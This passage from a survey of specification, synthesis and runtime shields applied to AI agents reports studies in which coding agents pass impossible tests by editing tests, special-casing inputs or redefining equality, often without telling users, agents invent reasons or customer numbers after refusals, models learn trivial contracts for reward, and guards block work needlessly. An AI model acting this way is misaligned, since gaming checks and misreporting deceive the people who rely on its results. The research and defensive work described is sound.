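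They trained each agent for 200,000 steps and repeated this ten times. DQN is a standard learning algorithm, while CPO and PPO-Lag are designed to limit rule violations during training without a shield. The fixed shield in the table enforces both original rules but lets the agent's action through when those rules conflict. An episode counts as a success only if the controller never breaks the repaired rules. Rewards are negative because they represent costs.

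| Controller | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized from the original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Synthesized from the repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| DQN without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| DQN with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| CPO | 100% | 1% | −780 |
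| PPO-Lag | 100% | 1% | −691 |

The adaptive shield clearly helps, since it prevents every violation and reduces reward only slightly compared with the fixed shield. But the 0% and 100% figures exaggerate how often the other agents broke the rules. The agent with the fixed shield was inside the winning region for 99% of its steps after the change, yet it broke a rule at least once in every episode. The measure also favours the adaptive shield, because it covers exactly the rules that this shield enforces after the repair. The test did not include a DQN agent that had the repaired shield from the start, so we can't tell how much reward the agent lost by having to adapt.

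Georgescu and colleagues also extend the specification to require that high water always clears eventually. The extended specification is unrealizable because methane could remain forever, so they assume that the mine is infinitely often free of methane for two steps in a row. In their simulator, methane clears with probability 0.25 at each step, so this assumption holds with probability 1, as GF a does for the simulated arbiter. If the assumption failed in a real mine, the monitoring program could only warn that methane had been present for an unusually long time.

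The second test uses the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumes that each step underwater uses one of the 64 units of oxygen. After training, the researchers change the game so that the submarine uses two units per step once its supply falls to 48. An unshielded agent trained with PPO, another standard algorithm, ran out of oxygen in most training episodes. For about a quarter of its steps, it was already in a position where it could not guarantee that it would avoid running out.

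| Agent | Success after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 0% | 0 |
| PPO with a fixed shield | 0% | 0 |
| PPO with the repaired shield from the start | 100% | 76 |
| PPO with the adaptive shield | 100% | 59 |
| CPO | 100% | 20 |
| PPO-Lag | 100% | 22 |

The averages for the two successful shields are too uncertain to rank them, since each comes from only five training runs. Success here means only that the submarine never ran out of oxygen. The original specification also required it to rescue divers at four depths, and the repair deleted this requirement for the two deepest. The deletion seems justified. The submarine needs 12, 22, 34 and 46 steps to reach the four depths and return, but a full tank lasts only 32 steps at the faster rate of oxygen use, which the specification assumes never ends once it begins.

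The success rate does not count the lost rescues, because Georgescu and colleagues did not score a goal that the shield cannot enforce. CPO and PPO-Lag also have perfect success rates, but their low rewards show that they achieved little else. Georgescu and colleagues describe the policies of both as highly conservative. Like the robot that avoids calls, these agents followed the scored rule but did little of the work that the rule was meant to make safe.

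## Coding agents given impossible tests or weak specifications

Coding agents are language models that read and edit files, run programs and submit the result. Their formal goal is usually a set of tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the output with an expected value. Some developers instead use a contract, which consists of preconditions on the input and postconditions on the output. A tool called a verifier tries to prove that the output satisfies the postconditions for every input that satisfies the preconditions. Tests and contracts can be impossible to satisfy, like the two-client arbiter's guarantees, or so weak that a useless program satisfies them.

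### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied what coding agents do when no program can pass the tests without violating the specification. The researchers took 103 hard programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench collection and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real faults in open-source Python projects. They made two versions of each task. The one-off version changes the expected output of a single test, and the conflicting version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. For example, if the description implies that f(2) is 4, the one-off version requires 5 and the conflicting version requires both 4 and 5. A language model wrote the changes. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any version that still passed with the original correct fix or with no change to the code.

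In the main experiments, Zhong and colleagues instructed agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. They therefore count every pass as a cheat. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. The setup may explain part of this gap, because agents had no tools for the puzzles and most models cheated more when they had tools. On SWE-bench, agents cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty does not explain the cheating there.

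Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote a special case for the input in the faulty test. Some made the program count its calls so that it could return different outputs for the same input. A few redefined equality. GPT-5, for instance, passed a test that required one value to equal two different strings by creating a value that counts as equal to any string. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods at least 14% of the time.

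### Instructions, access and permission to stop

Small changes in wording greatly affected how often the models cheated on the puzzles. When told only to write a function that met the description and not to change the tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting versions. With the stricter instruction to stop and explain, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

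Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided this loss and kept agents from editing them, though agents could still write special cases, count calls or redefine equality.

Zhong and colleagues also let agents end a task by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Synthesis tools have always had this option, since they can report that no controller exists. Without this option, a coding agent whose tests keep failing has no accepted way to finish except to pass them.

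*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports a similar effect on tasks where the code was already correct and the agent should have left it alone. Agents often changed it anyway, but did better when the instructions described making no change as a success. Agents also stop when they shouldn't. When the researchers applied only part of a fix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a meaningful edit in 29% of cases and resolved the issue in 9%. An agent may be wrong when it reports that it should not proceed, whereas a synthesis tool can support its verdict with a counterstrategy.

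### Results for models released in 2026

Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave 44 model versions the same 20 small programming tasks. Each task had five tests, and the fifth contradicted the task description. One task was to write a function that recognizes palindromes, but its fifth test required the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each version attempted every task three times, once without pressure, once after a message about earlier failures and once under a threat of being shut down and replaced.

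Agents cheated in 64% of the 2,640 attempts, almost always in the program itself. They edited the test file only eight times. Pressure made little difference, but the model version mattered a lot. The table compares a version from April to July 2026 with the latest one tested from the same family. The last column shows how often a keyword search found the conflict mentioned in the latest version's final report, though the search missed some reports that mentioned it.

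| Family | Earlier version | Cheated | Latest version | Cheated | Mentioned the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 5 | 80% | Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 92% |
| GPT | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 87% |
| Gemini | 3.6 Flash | 100% | 4 Argon | 13% | 57% |
| Qwen | 3.7 Plus | 68% | 3.8 Max | 17% | 97% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 67% | V4.1 Flash | 43% | 85% |
| Kimi | K3 | 95% | K3.1 Pro | 90% | 17% |

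Zhong and colleagues concluded that stronger models generally cheat more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend with capability in its own evaluation, and suggests that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model. The sudden falls in the table fit AISI's explanation better, though Ozer and colleagues could not observe what changed in training. They also warn that newer models may recognize when they are being tested and behave differently in real use.

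Their instructions differed from those of *ImpossibleBench*. They forbade changes to the test file and said the task would be accepted only if all tests passed, but they did not say the description took priority. An agent that wrote a special case violated the description but obeyed every instruction about the tests. The high rates therefore partly measure which of two conflicting instructions a model follows.

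A model that never cheats on these tasks can still cheat on harder ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in the 60 attempts that Ozer and colleagues recorded. But in *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran the same model with tools on the *ImpossibleBench* puzzles, and it cheated on 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%). Claude Opus 5.5 cheated on 5.6% and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 3.3%. None of the three passed a conflicting task. Adding a one-sentence instruction not to write special cases for tests cut Sonnet's cheats on 60 of the one-off tasks from 22 to 1.

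When Ghosh asked for a final report after each of 55 cheats, every report disclosed the special case. Before being asked, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote no text for the user. Ozer and colleagues, who always required a report, estimate that about half of the cheating agents mentioned the faulty test, compared with about 83% of the honest ones. Asking for a report therefore gives a developer a fair chance of learning about the conflict, which test results alone would show as a success.

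### Is an impossible test an unrealizable specification?

The five palindrome tests don't contradict each other, so a synthesis tool given only those tests would return a program that passes all five, perhaps a list of five stored answers, rather than report that they are unrealizable. The tool could detect the conflict only if someone also formalized the description. The description and the fifth test would then form an unrealizable core, because no program satisfies both, though each can be satisfied alone. An agent that writes a special case passes the tests but violates the description, which isn't checked by a computer because it exists only in English.

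Even the conflicting versions are impossible only if equal inputs must always get equal answers, a rule that is left unstated. No mathematical function gives both 4 and 5 for the input 2, but a program that counts its calls can return 4 the first time and 5 the second. A synthesized controller may do the same, because its outputs can depend on the whole history of play. To rule this out, the designer has to add the rule as a guarantee. Redefining equality has no counterpart in synthesis, because a controller cannot change what the symbols in its specification mean.

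An agent that edits a test is like the robot that holds its own door shut. The developer assumes that the test file will still express the same requirement when the agent finishes, and the agent makes that assumption false. In synthesis terms, the goal is not well-separated. Making the test file read-only prevents the agent from making the assumption false, just as a rule against blocking the door would prevent the robot from doing so.

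An agent that edits a test differs from the robot that blocks the door in two ways. First, the robot satisfies the specification it was given, while the agent satisfies an altered one, and its code would still fail the original test. Second, a synthesized controller acts only through its declared outputs, so a tool can examine every way it might break an assumption, but nobody can list everything an agent might do with a command line. OpenAI tests whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

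An agent can also make an assumption true when it should have told the user that it was false. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, describes tasks on a graphical desktop that rest on a false premise, such as a request to forward an email that does not exist. When asked to tag a nonexistent entry in an issue tracker, the model sometimes created the entry and then tagged it. A synthesis tool would treat this as legitimate cooperation with the environment if the specification allowed the controller to create entries. But the user probably wanted to tag an entry that somebody else had written. Anthropic found that the model did this kind of thing much less often than its predecessors and responded better to instructions against it.

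### Proving that a task is impossible

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) tries to give coding tasks something like an unrealizability verdict before an agent starts work. Such a verdict would be useful partly because an agent that cheats can do damage. In one of the paper's corrupted tasks, an agent passed the tests by deleting a security measure, despite an instruction in the task description to preserve it.

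Their method uses three language-model agents and Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The first agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean program that computes the intended output for any input. The second translates the tests into Lean without judging them. The third matches each test to the corresponding input of the specification. Lean then tries to establish

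¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

which says that no program f satisfies both the formalized description and the formalized tests. The proof itself is easy, since Lean runs the specification on the test's input and finds that the two outputs differ.

With GPT-5.6 Sol in all three roles, the method proved a conflict in 51.1% of corrupted SWE-bench tasks and found evidence of one, but no proof, in about another 6%. It wrongly cleared 8.1% and was inconclusive on the rest. When the same model was asked directly whether each task was consistent, a group of five votes wrongly cleared 39.8%. The method raised false alarms on 6.0% of the uncorrupted tasks, compared with 2.3% for the votes. Biyani and Dvijotham report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on 81% of the SWE-bench tasks when it works as the coding agent. Since the model can identify many of these conflicts when that is its job, failure to understand the task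 does not fully explain its cheating.

An unrealizability verdict can be wrong if the formulas misstate the task, and here a language model wrote them. When Biyani and Dvijotham inspected 60 successful proofs, they judged 52 of the formalizations faithful, two weak and six spurious. Writing the specification as a program probably contributes to such errors, because a program has to return a particular output for every input. Where the description permits several answers, the model must pick one, and a test that requires another will look like a contradiction. In 51 of the 349 corrupted tasks, the changed test concerned behaviour that the description didn't cover, so the right answer was inconclusive.

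They also collected 22 tests from recent GitHub projects that had contradicted the intended behaviour. The tool reported nine conflicts, eight of them with proofs, wrongly cleared one task and was inconclusive on twelve. The detection rate is low, but people had made these mistakes in ordinary work, whereas most research on unrealizable specifications uses planted faults.

### Contracts that a useless program satisfies

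No proof of conflict can help when a specification asks for too little. Suppose we want a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, and we write this contract in Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The postcondition requires that no number in the output is larger than one that comes after it, but the contract does not require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies the postcondition, since an empty list has no two numbers to compare. Obvious fixes can still leave gaps.

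| The output must be sorted and also | A wrong program that still passes |
|---|---|
| have the same length as the input | return a list of zeros of that length |
| have the same length and contain the same distinct values | turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 2 |
| contain each value as many times as the input does | none, for whole numbers |

The last version, written `multiset(b) == multiset(a)` in Dafny, allows only one output for a list of plain numbers. If the list contains records to be sorted by date, this version still lets the program reorder records that share a date, which some users would mind.

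Language models write contracts with such gaps too. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a model's contract for a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The postcondition covers only lowercase input, and for that input it requires only that the output be some capital letter. A program that always returned "A" would satisfy it. The precondition is too strict, since it excludes characters such as "+" that the method handles correctly. The verifier accepted the contract because the existing code satisfies it.

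Training can reward such contracts. In *SpecRL* (2026), a model learns by reinforcement to write contracts for existing programs. A contract that verifies but demands nothing of the program can receive a higher reward than a serious attempt that the verifier cannot prove. The model may therefore learn to write `ensures true`, which every program satisfies, or `requires false`, which permits no input. Writing `requires false` is like making the contradictory assumptions that left the fire-fighting robot standing at its starting point. The training procedure gives zero reward to both kinds of contract, and to answers that alter the program or add statements the verifier must take on trust. A rule against trivial clauses is a sensible minimum, but it would not exclude the letter-swapping contract, whose clauses are not trivial in this sense.

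### Detecting weak contracts

Mutation testing is a common way to find weak contracts. It checks whether a contract still accepts a damaged program. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) counts a contract as complete if the verifier rejects every damaged version. For our sorting contract, a version that skips the sorting would fail, but one that drops the last number would pass, revealing the gap. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) similarly measures whether postconditions distinguish defective code from correct code, using 420 tasks from real Python and Java projects.

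The scores can mislead, since a verifier may reject a damaged program only because it cannot find a proof. In *Spec-Harness*, an empty contract scored 0.09 for completeness because the verifier could not prove a range check in one damaged version. A low score also does not show whether to strengthen the postcondition or relax the precondition, and the letter-swapping contract needed both.

Ordinary tests can check a program's contract as well as its code. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used them to check contracts for 110 Dafny programs. When one Dafny method calls another, the verifier relies on the called method's contract and ignores its code. A test asserting that `Sort([3,1,2])` returns `[1,2,3]` therefore fails under our first contract, even if the code sorts correctly, because the contract does not imply that result. Claude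 Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote weak postconditions or omitted them, and the tests exposed these gaps even though the programs verified. This method depends on the tests being correct, and *ImpossibleBench* deliberately made its tests incorrect.

When an expert has already written a good specification, a tool can try to prove that a generated one is equivalent to it. Biyani and Dvijotham did this with 187 short problems from VERINA, a benchmark of verified programming in Lean, and proved 180 of the generated specifications equivalent to the human-written ones. This is strong evidence that current models can formalize small, clearly described tasks. Real projects are less tidy and rarely have a reference specification. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that postconditions written by earlier language models caught one in eight bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects.

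### When the contract is all the agent has

In the work described so far, models wrote contracts for programs. Benchmarks for "vericoding" reverse the task: they give a model a contract and ask for a program with a proof. CLEVER does this in Lean. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications and found success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Adding a description in English made no significant difference. Success meant that the verifier accepted the program, so this result does not show whether descriptions bring programs closer to what people want.

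Training on such tasks could encourage a model to exploit weak contracts. The model has to supply intermediate claims about what each loop has done so far to verify a real sorting program, while the program that returns an empty list needs hardly any proof. The risk is probably greatest in setups like the one in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), where the specification is the only statement of what the program is for.

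Outside such training, a language model has information that a synthesis tool lacks. Its pretraining data includes many sorting programs, so the name `Sort` would probably be enough to make it write a real one, whatever the contract omits. Experiments by Ozer and colleagues offer some evidence for this. Five tests do not define a palindrome, and a program that stored the five expected answers would have passed them. The agents still generally wrote a program for the task as described, and departed from it to satisfy the fifth test. In 982 of the 1,700 cheats, the code contained a special case for that test's exact input, which leaves most other answers intact. In many of the other cheats, the agent changed the general logic instead, which made more answers wrong. One search program, for example, returned the wrong position for every value it found in the middle of a list.

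## Language models that write specifications, and agents bound by written rules

A contract for a sorting program describes a single call, while rules about the order of events need temporal logic. Researchers combine language models with temporal logic in two ways. Some have the models write specifications and build circuits that satisfy them. Others check each tool call a language-model agent makes against rules from a manual.

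### A language model in place of the solver

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) tests whether general-purpose language models can do the work of a synthesis tool. The researchers took all 1,586 specifications from the LTL track of the 2025 synthesis competition and removed the comments and titles, which might have given hints. For each specification, they prompted a model to write a circuit in Verilog, a standard hardware description language. If the model classified the specification as unrealizable, it had to write a counterstrategy instead, which is a circuit for the environment.

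A model checker then tests the circuit against the specification. If the circuit fails, the checker returns a counterexample, an execution that violates the specification. The researchers gave this to the model and asked it to repair the circuit, allowing two repairs. The checker covers every possible execution, so a circuit that passes is correct relative to the formulas, however the model produced it. Claims of unrealizability can also be checked. A coding agent that declares a task impossible may be wrong, but here the model has to support its verdict with a counterstrategy that a machine can check.

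| Solver | Solved at first attempt | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| ltlsynt (competition winner) | 1,297 | – | – |
| SemML (runner-up) | 1,295 | – | – |

GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the specifications, and the best dedicated tool solved 82%. The models' true scores may be higher, because the model checker ran out of time on some of their circuits. The dedicated tools had an hour and 160 GB of memory for each specification. With unlimited time and memory, their algorithms would settle every case, but there is no such guarantee for a language model.

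Two months earlier, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis had reported a much worse result in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026), where GPT-5 solved 229 of the 1,586. *Natural Synthesis* attributes its better result to including unrealizable specifications, asking for Verilog instead of circuits made of individual logic gates, returning counterexamples, and letting the models reason for longer.

The first change affects which specifications the scores include. Egolf and colleagues dealt only with realizable specifications, so it is fairer to compare their 229 with the 640 realizable ones that GPT-5.5 solved at its first attempt. Reasoning clearly matters, since GPT-5.5 solved 123 specifications without it and 911 at the lowest reasoning setting. Counterexamples matter less, adding 75 solutions for GPT-5.5 and 162 for Gemini. No experiment isolates the effect of Verilog or of using a newer model, so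 we can't tell how much either contributed.

### A loophole in the example

The paper's introductory example is a detector that watches 27 clients and turns on a signal, allFinished, once every client has finished since the signal was last on. Under one of its rules, the signal must stay off until every client has finished at least once. The printed specification lists this rule under the heading INITIALLY, and the competition's format treats everything under that heading as an assumption.

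A detector can therefore turn on allFinished at the first step, while some clients are still working. This makes the assumption false, and the specification then requires nothing more of the detector. The circuit printed beside the specification instead waits for all the clients, as the English description requires, perhaps because names such as "finished" suggest the purpose. But the model checker would accept both circuits, so neither the models' scores nor those of the dedicated tools measure how many circuits do what the designers wanted.

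The researchers also asked for circuits that work for any number of clients, the problem that Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov had tackled for the AMBA arbiter. No algorithm can solve this problem in general, or even check every proposed solution. Gemini solved an average of 38.3 of 57 families of specifications with the help of counterexamples, and GPT-5.5 solved 35.7. A family counted as solved if the circuit was correct at every size tested, up to the largest in the competition.

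### From English to temporal logic

For each of the 57 families, the researchers then wrote an English description, with the number of clients fixed at the largest size in the competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the descriptions into the competition's format. It had three attempts at each and received syntax error messages. A separate tool tried to prove each translation equivalent to the original specification. The figures are averages over three runs.

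| Result of the translation | Number out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Never syntactically valid | 12.7 |
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 9.3 |
| Proved different from the reference | 8.7 |
| No answer within 30 minutes | 26.3 |

Only 18 translations received a verdict, and about half of those were equivalent to the reference. The share of equivalent translations could be anywhere from 16% to 62%, depending on the 26.3 undecided ones. A translation that differs from the reference may still be correct, because the English may allow more than one reading.

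The model then built circuits from its own translations. The researchers used its first attempts, even those with syntax errors, because repairing the syntax sometimes changed the meaning. On average, 33.7 circuits satisfied the model's own specification, 30.0 satisfied the reference, and 25.7 satisfied both. The researchers take the last figure as a sign that the translation is "often precise enough to specify the intended behavior fully".

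That conclusion is too strong. A correct circuit also satisfies any formula weaker than the reference, so a translation that lost half of its guarantees could still count toward the 25.7. An empty specification would score highest, because every circuit satisfies it.

The figures are more useful for judging how far an engineer can trust a successful check. In practice, the engineer has no reference, only the model's formula. Of the 33.7 circuits that passed against that formula, 8, or about one in four, were not confirmed against the reference. Some of the eight may be correct, since a check can also run out of time. Still, this is a high proportion for hardware, which nobody can patch after production. The same model wrote both the formula and the circuit, so if it misread the English, the circuit could satisfy the formula and both could be wrong. The student teams had this problem when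 they wrote both the assumptions and the simulated environment.

Gemini did slightly better when it skipped the formal step and wrote circuits directly from the English, with 31.7 satisfying the reference, compared with 30.0 by way of a formula. The difference is small for three runs. The researchers suspect that the competition's format adds difficulty and that the models benefit from staying in natural language. They would still keep the formal step, because engineers can inspect a formula, correct it, resolve ambiguities in it and verify the circuit against it. Verification is the best reason, since a circuit made from English alone has no formula to check it against. Inspection is a weaker reason, because trained people often misjudge what a temporal formula allows.

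### Well-formed and still wrong

Earlier translators often produced output that was syntactically valid but had the wrong meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. In one benchmark it cites, GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal planning language, and its output was syntactically valid in 96.1% of cases but correct in 24.8%. For LTL, a 2023 tool called nl2spec reached 44.4% accuracy alone and 86.11% when users could clarify ambiguous requirements. Current models would probably do better, but they would still have to ask users what they meant when a sentence is ambiguous.

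*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) studies translation into a logic that can also express what agents can achieve. In this logic, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F p means that the group A has a strategy that eventually makes p true, whatever everyone else does. Realizability is a claim of this kind, with the system as the only member of the group. Two experts wrote 1,100 English sentences, many of them deliberately ambiguous, and matching formulas. For example, "Every agent can prevent a breach" may refer to one breach or to a different breach for each agent. The best small model trained on these pairs translated 84% of sentences correctly, and the best commercial model, given only a few examples, translated 86% correctly.

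A language model had to judge whether each translation was correct, and the strongest commercial models turned out to be the least reliable judges, because they rejected faithful paraphrases. The experts' own formulas are not always exact either. One sentence says that a drone can guarantee its eventual return to base and that a rover can too. The reference formula is

⟨⟨Drone⟩⟩ F at_base ∧ ⟨⟨Rover⟩⟩ F at_base

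Three specialists had reviewed the dataset, but both halves of the formula use the same variable, so it doesn't specify which vehicle has returned. If at_base refers to the drone, a rover that can only fetch the drone makes the second half true.

### A rule from the manual to the blocked call

Companies that use language models as agents usually have manuals that tell human staff how to do the job. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, turn such rules into formulas and check every tool call before it runs. They use τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an agent for help with shop orders or flights. One of the shop's rules is that the agent must identify the customer, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. Their system, Agent-C, has its own language for such rules. In LTL, its version of this one has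 the form

¬details W identified

Here "details" means that the agent asks for the details of an order, and "identified" means that it has looked up a customer by email and found the owner of that order.

The translation changes the rule. As printed, it accepts only a lookup by email, so the agent could not help a customer it had identified by name and postcode. It also requires the customer to own the order, which the English sentence does not state.

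In one test, a customer called Sofia Li wants to return a camera and gives an order number. Kamath and colleagues first run the agent with DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges each call. The agent immediately looks up the order and discloses its details to a person it has not identified. Under Agent-C, the agent proposes the same call. Agent-C adds the call to the record of earlier calls, translates the record and the rules into first-order logic, and uses a solver to check whether any continuation of the record satisfies all the rules. None does, because the agent needed to look up the customer's identity first and nothing it does later can change that order. The call therefore never runs, and the agent has to try again. If the model's weights are open, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and have the model write a different one. Otherwise, it has to prompt the model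 again.

Another rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The formula requires the payment method to match the original or have "gift_card" in its name. Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but somebody else's gift card would also pass, unless the refund tool itself rejected it.

They prove that every run that ends normally obeys the formulas. The proof assumes that no other process changes the shop's database while the agent is working. If a human colleague could cancel an order between the check and the call, the assumption would be false and the guarantee might not hold.

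### Duties as well as prohibitions

A rule of the form "no A until B" never requires the agent to do A. An agent that does nothing obeys it, much as the AMBA arbiter without its fairness guarantee can leave the bus with Master 0 forever. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, therefore add duties to the prohibitions. Their example is a manual for business travel, whose first rule is to check the distance before making any booking:

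¬(book_train ∨ book_flight) W check_distance

The rule applies to each route separately, so a check for one trip doesn't permit a booking for another. A second rule forbids flights under 500 km. An agent could obey both rules by checking the distance and then stopping, so the specification also contains the duty F(train_booked ∨ flight_booked), which only a successful booking fulfils.

Their system, also called MENTOR, turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment. At each position in the game, it marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress on a duty. Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago, and the agent immediately tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule about distances and suggests checking the distance first. The distance is 700 km, so the agent may fly. But the manual reserves business class for urgent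 trips with no economy seat available. The user has given no urgent reason, so MENTOR blocks the business-class booking and suggests the same flight in economy. It also prevents the agent from ending the task before a booking succeeds.

The suggestions address a common failure of systems that only block. On a similar task, an older guard called AgentSpec stopped the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but 5 runs ended without any flight. In another test, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row because it wrongly treated each one as needing the user's confirmation. Agents without any guard often responded to a refusal by inventing an urgent reason.

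A duty can also be impossible to fulfil. The booking system could reject every request, so in the strict sense of synthesis no agent can guarantee a booking. The duty makes sense only if we assume that some booking will eventually succeed. MENTOR has a crude safeguard for when this assumption fails, which is that on one of its benchmarks it lets the agent stop after 25 calls even if duties remain. If the manual allows the agent to give up under some condition, somebody has to write that exception into the formula, for example as F(booked ∨ excused).

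### Violations and task success

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the table, a violation means that the agent broke at least one rule during a task, and success means that it completed the task without breaking any.

| Agent and domain | Violations, unguarded | Violations, Agent-C | Success, unguarded | Success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 7% | 0% | 77% | 80% |
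| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 30% | 0% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, shop | 8% | 0% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 29% | 0% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 62% | 0% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 65% | 0% | 17% | 36% |

The zeros are expected, given the proof. The more informative results are that success did not fall and that the weakest model gained most. The rules made a larger difference in 17 further shop tasks, where the customer tried to get something forbidden. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 76% of these tasks and carried out the harmful request in 29%, while with Agent-C both rates were zero.

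Anand and colleagues use a stricter measure, the share of tasks in which all five runs pass the benchmark's own compliance test. They do not separate broken rules from unfinished tasks.

| Agent | Domain | Without MENTOR | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Company operations | 62% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Shop | 21% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Airline | 34% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Company operations | 64% | 72% |
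| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Shop | 23% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Airline | 55% | 64% |

MENTOR helped in every case, but most shop tasks still failed at least once in five runs. Its results depend heavily on the language models used with the formulas. One of these models writes the specification. When Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules for the operations domain, an agent based on the small model Qwen3 succeeded three times out of three on 64% of tasks, compared with only 34% when a Claude Sonnet model wrote them. Another model reads the user's request and the tools' replies and decides which of the specification's variables are true. The solver reasons exactly, but it starts from those decisions. In a second domain, replacing GPT-4.1 in this role with open models that had no special training cut the same agent's score from 80% to 7% or less.

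Kamath and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write their rules as formulas. A small agent scored the same on the shop tasks with these formulas as with handwritten ones, with no violations and 42% success. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the two sets of rules are equivalent, because formulas that differ only in situations absent from the 115 tasks would also produce the same scores.

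Anand and colleagues found a gap in the scoring of another benchmark, SOP-Bench. In one of its tasks, an agent must look up a patient's insurance and other details, then use the results to register the patient. The simulated registration tool returns the correct stored answer whatever the agent enters, and the scoring program checks only the tool's output. For an unguarded Qwen3 agent, 68% of the runs scored as successful contained a registration that didn't match the lookups. None of the successful runs under MENTOR's text-based shield contained such a mismatch, because one of the shield's rules compares the registration with the lookups. The scoring program is an incomplete specification, and the agents satisfied it without doing the work it was meant to measure.

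Blocking an agent's unsafe calls does not ensure that it completes its task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study by Sah and colleagues, also on τ-bench, in which a guard stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guard blocked one action, the agents tried others, often with invented customer numbers. The study used two fairly weak open models, and nobody has replicated its figures. Agent-C's better results suggest that the outcome depends on what happens after a refusal. Agent-C makes the model look for a permitted call, and its identification rule compares the customer with the owner recorded in the database, so an invented number doesn't help.

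### Checking the rules themselves

Before an agent starts work, its developer would want to know whether the rules are consistent, whether each rule has any effect, and whether the agent can still do its job. Agent-C reveals inconsistency only indirectly. If the rules contradict each other, no continuation satisfies them, so the solver rejects even the first call and the developer sees an agent that can do nothing.

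Rules that only forbid things can't contradict each other in this way, because an agent that makes no calls obeys them all. Suppose one rule requires the agent to identify the customer before opening a case, and another requires it to open a case before identifying the customer. The solver finds these rules satisfiable, but they hold only vacuously, because the agent can never do either. A developer could expose the mistake by using the same solver to check, for each tool, whether any permitted run uses that tool. Kamath and colleagues describe no such test of the whole rule set.

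Agent-C also assumes a helpful environment, since it checks only whether some permitted continuation exists. Suppose the agent must file a receipt after every refund, but may file one only after a manager has approved. Agent-C would allow the refund before the approval, because the manager might approve later. The rules would then still be satisfiable but no longer realizable, since the agent cannot file the receipt if the manager never approves.

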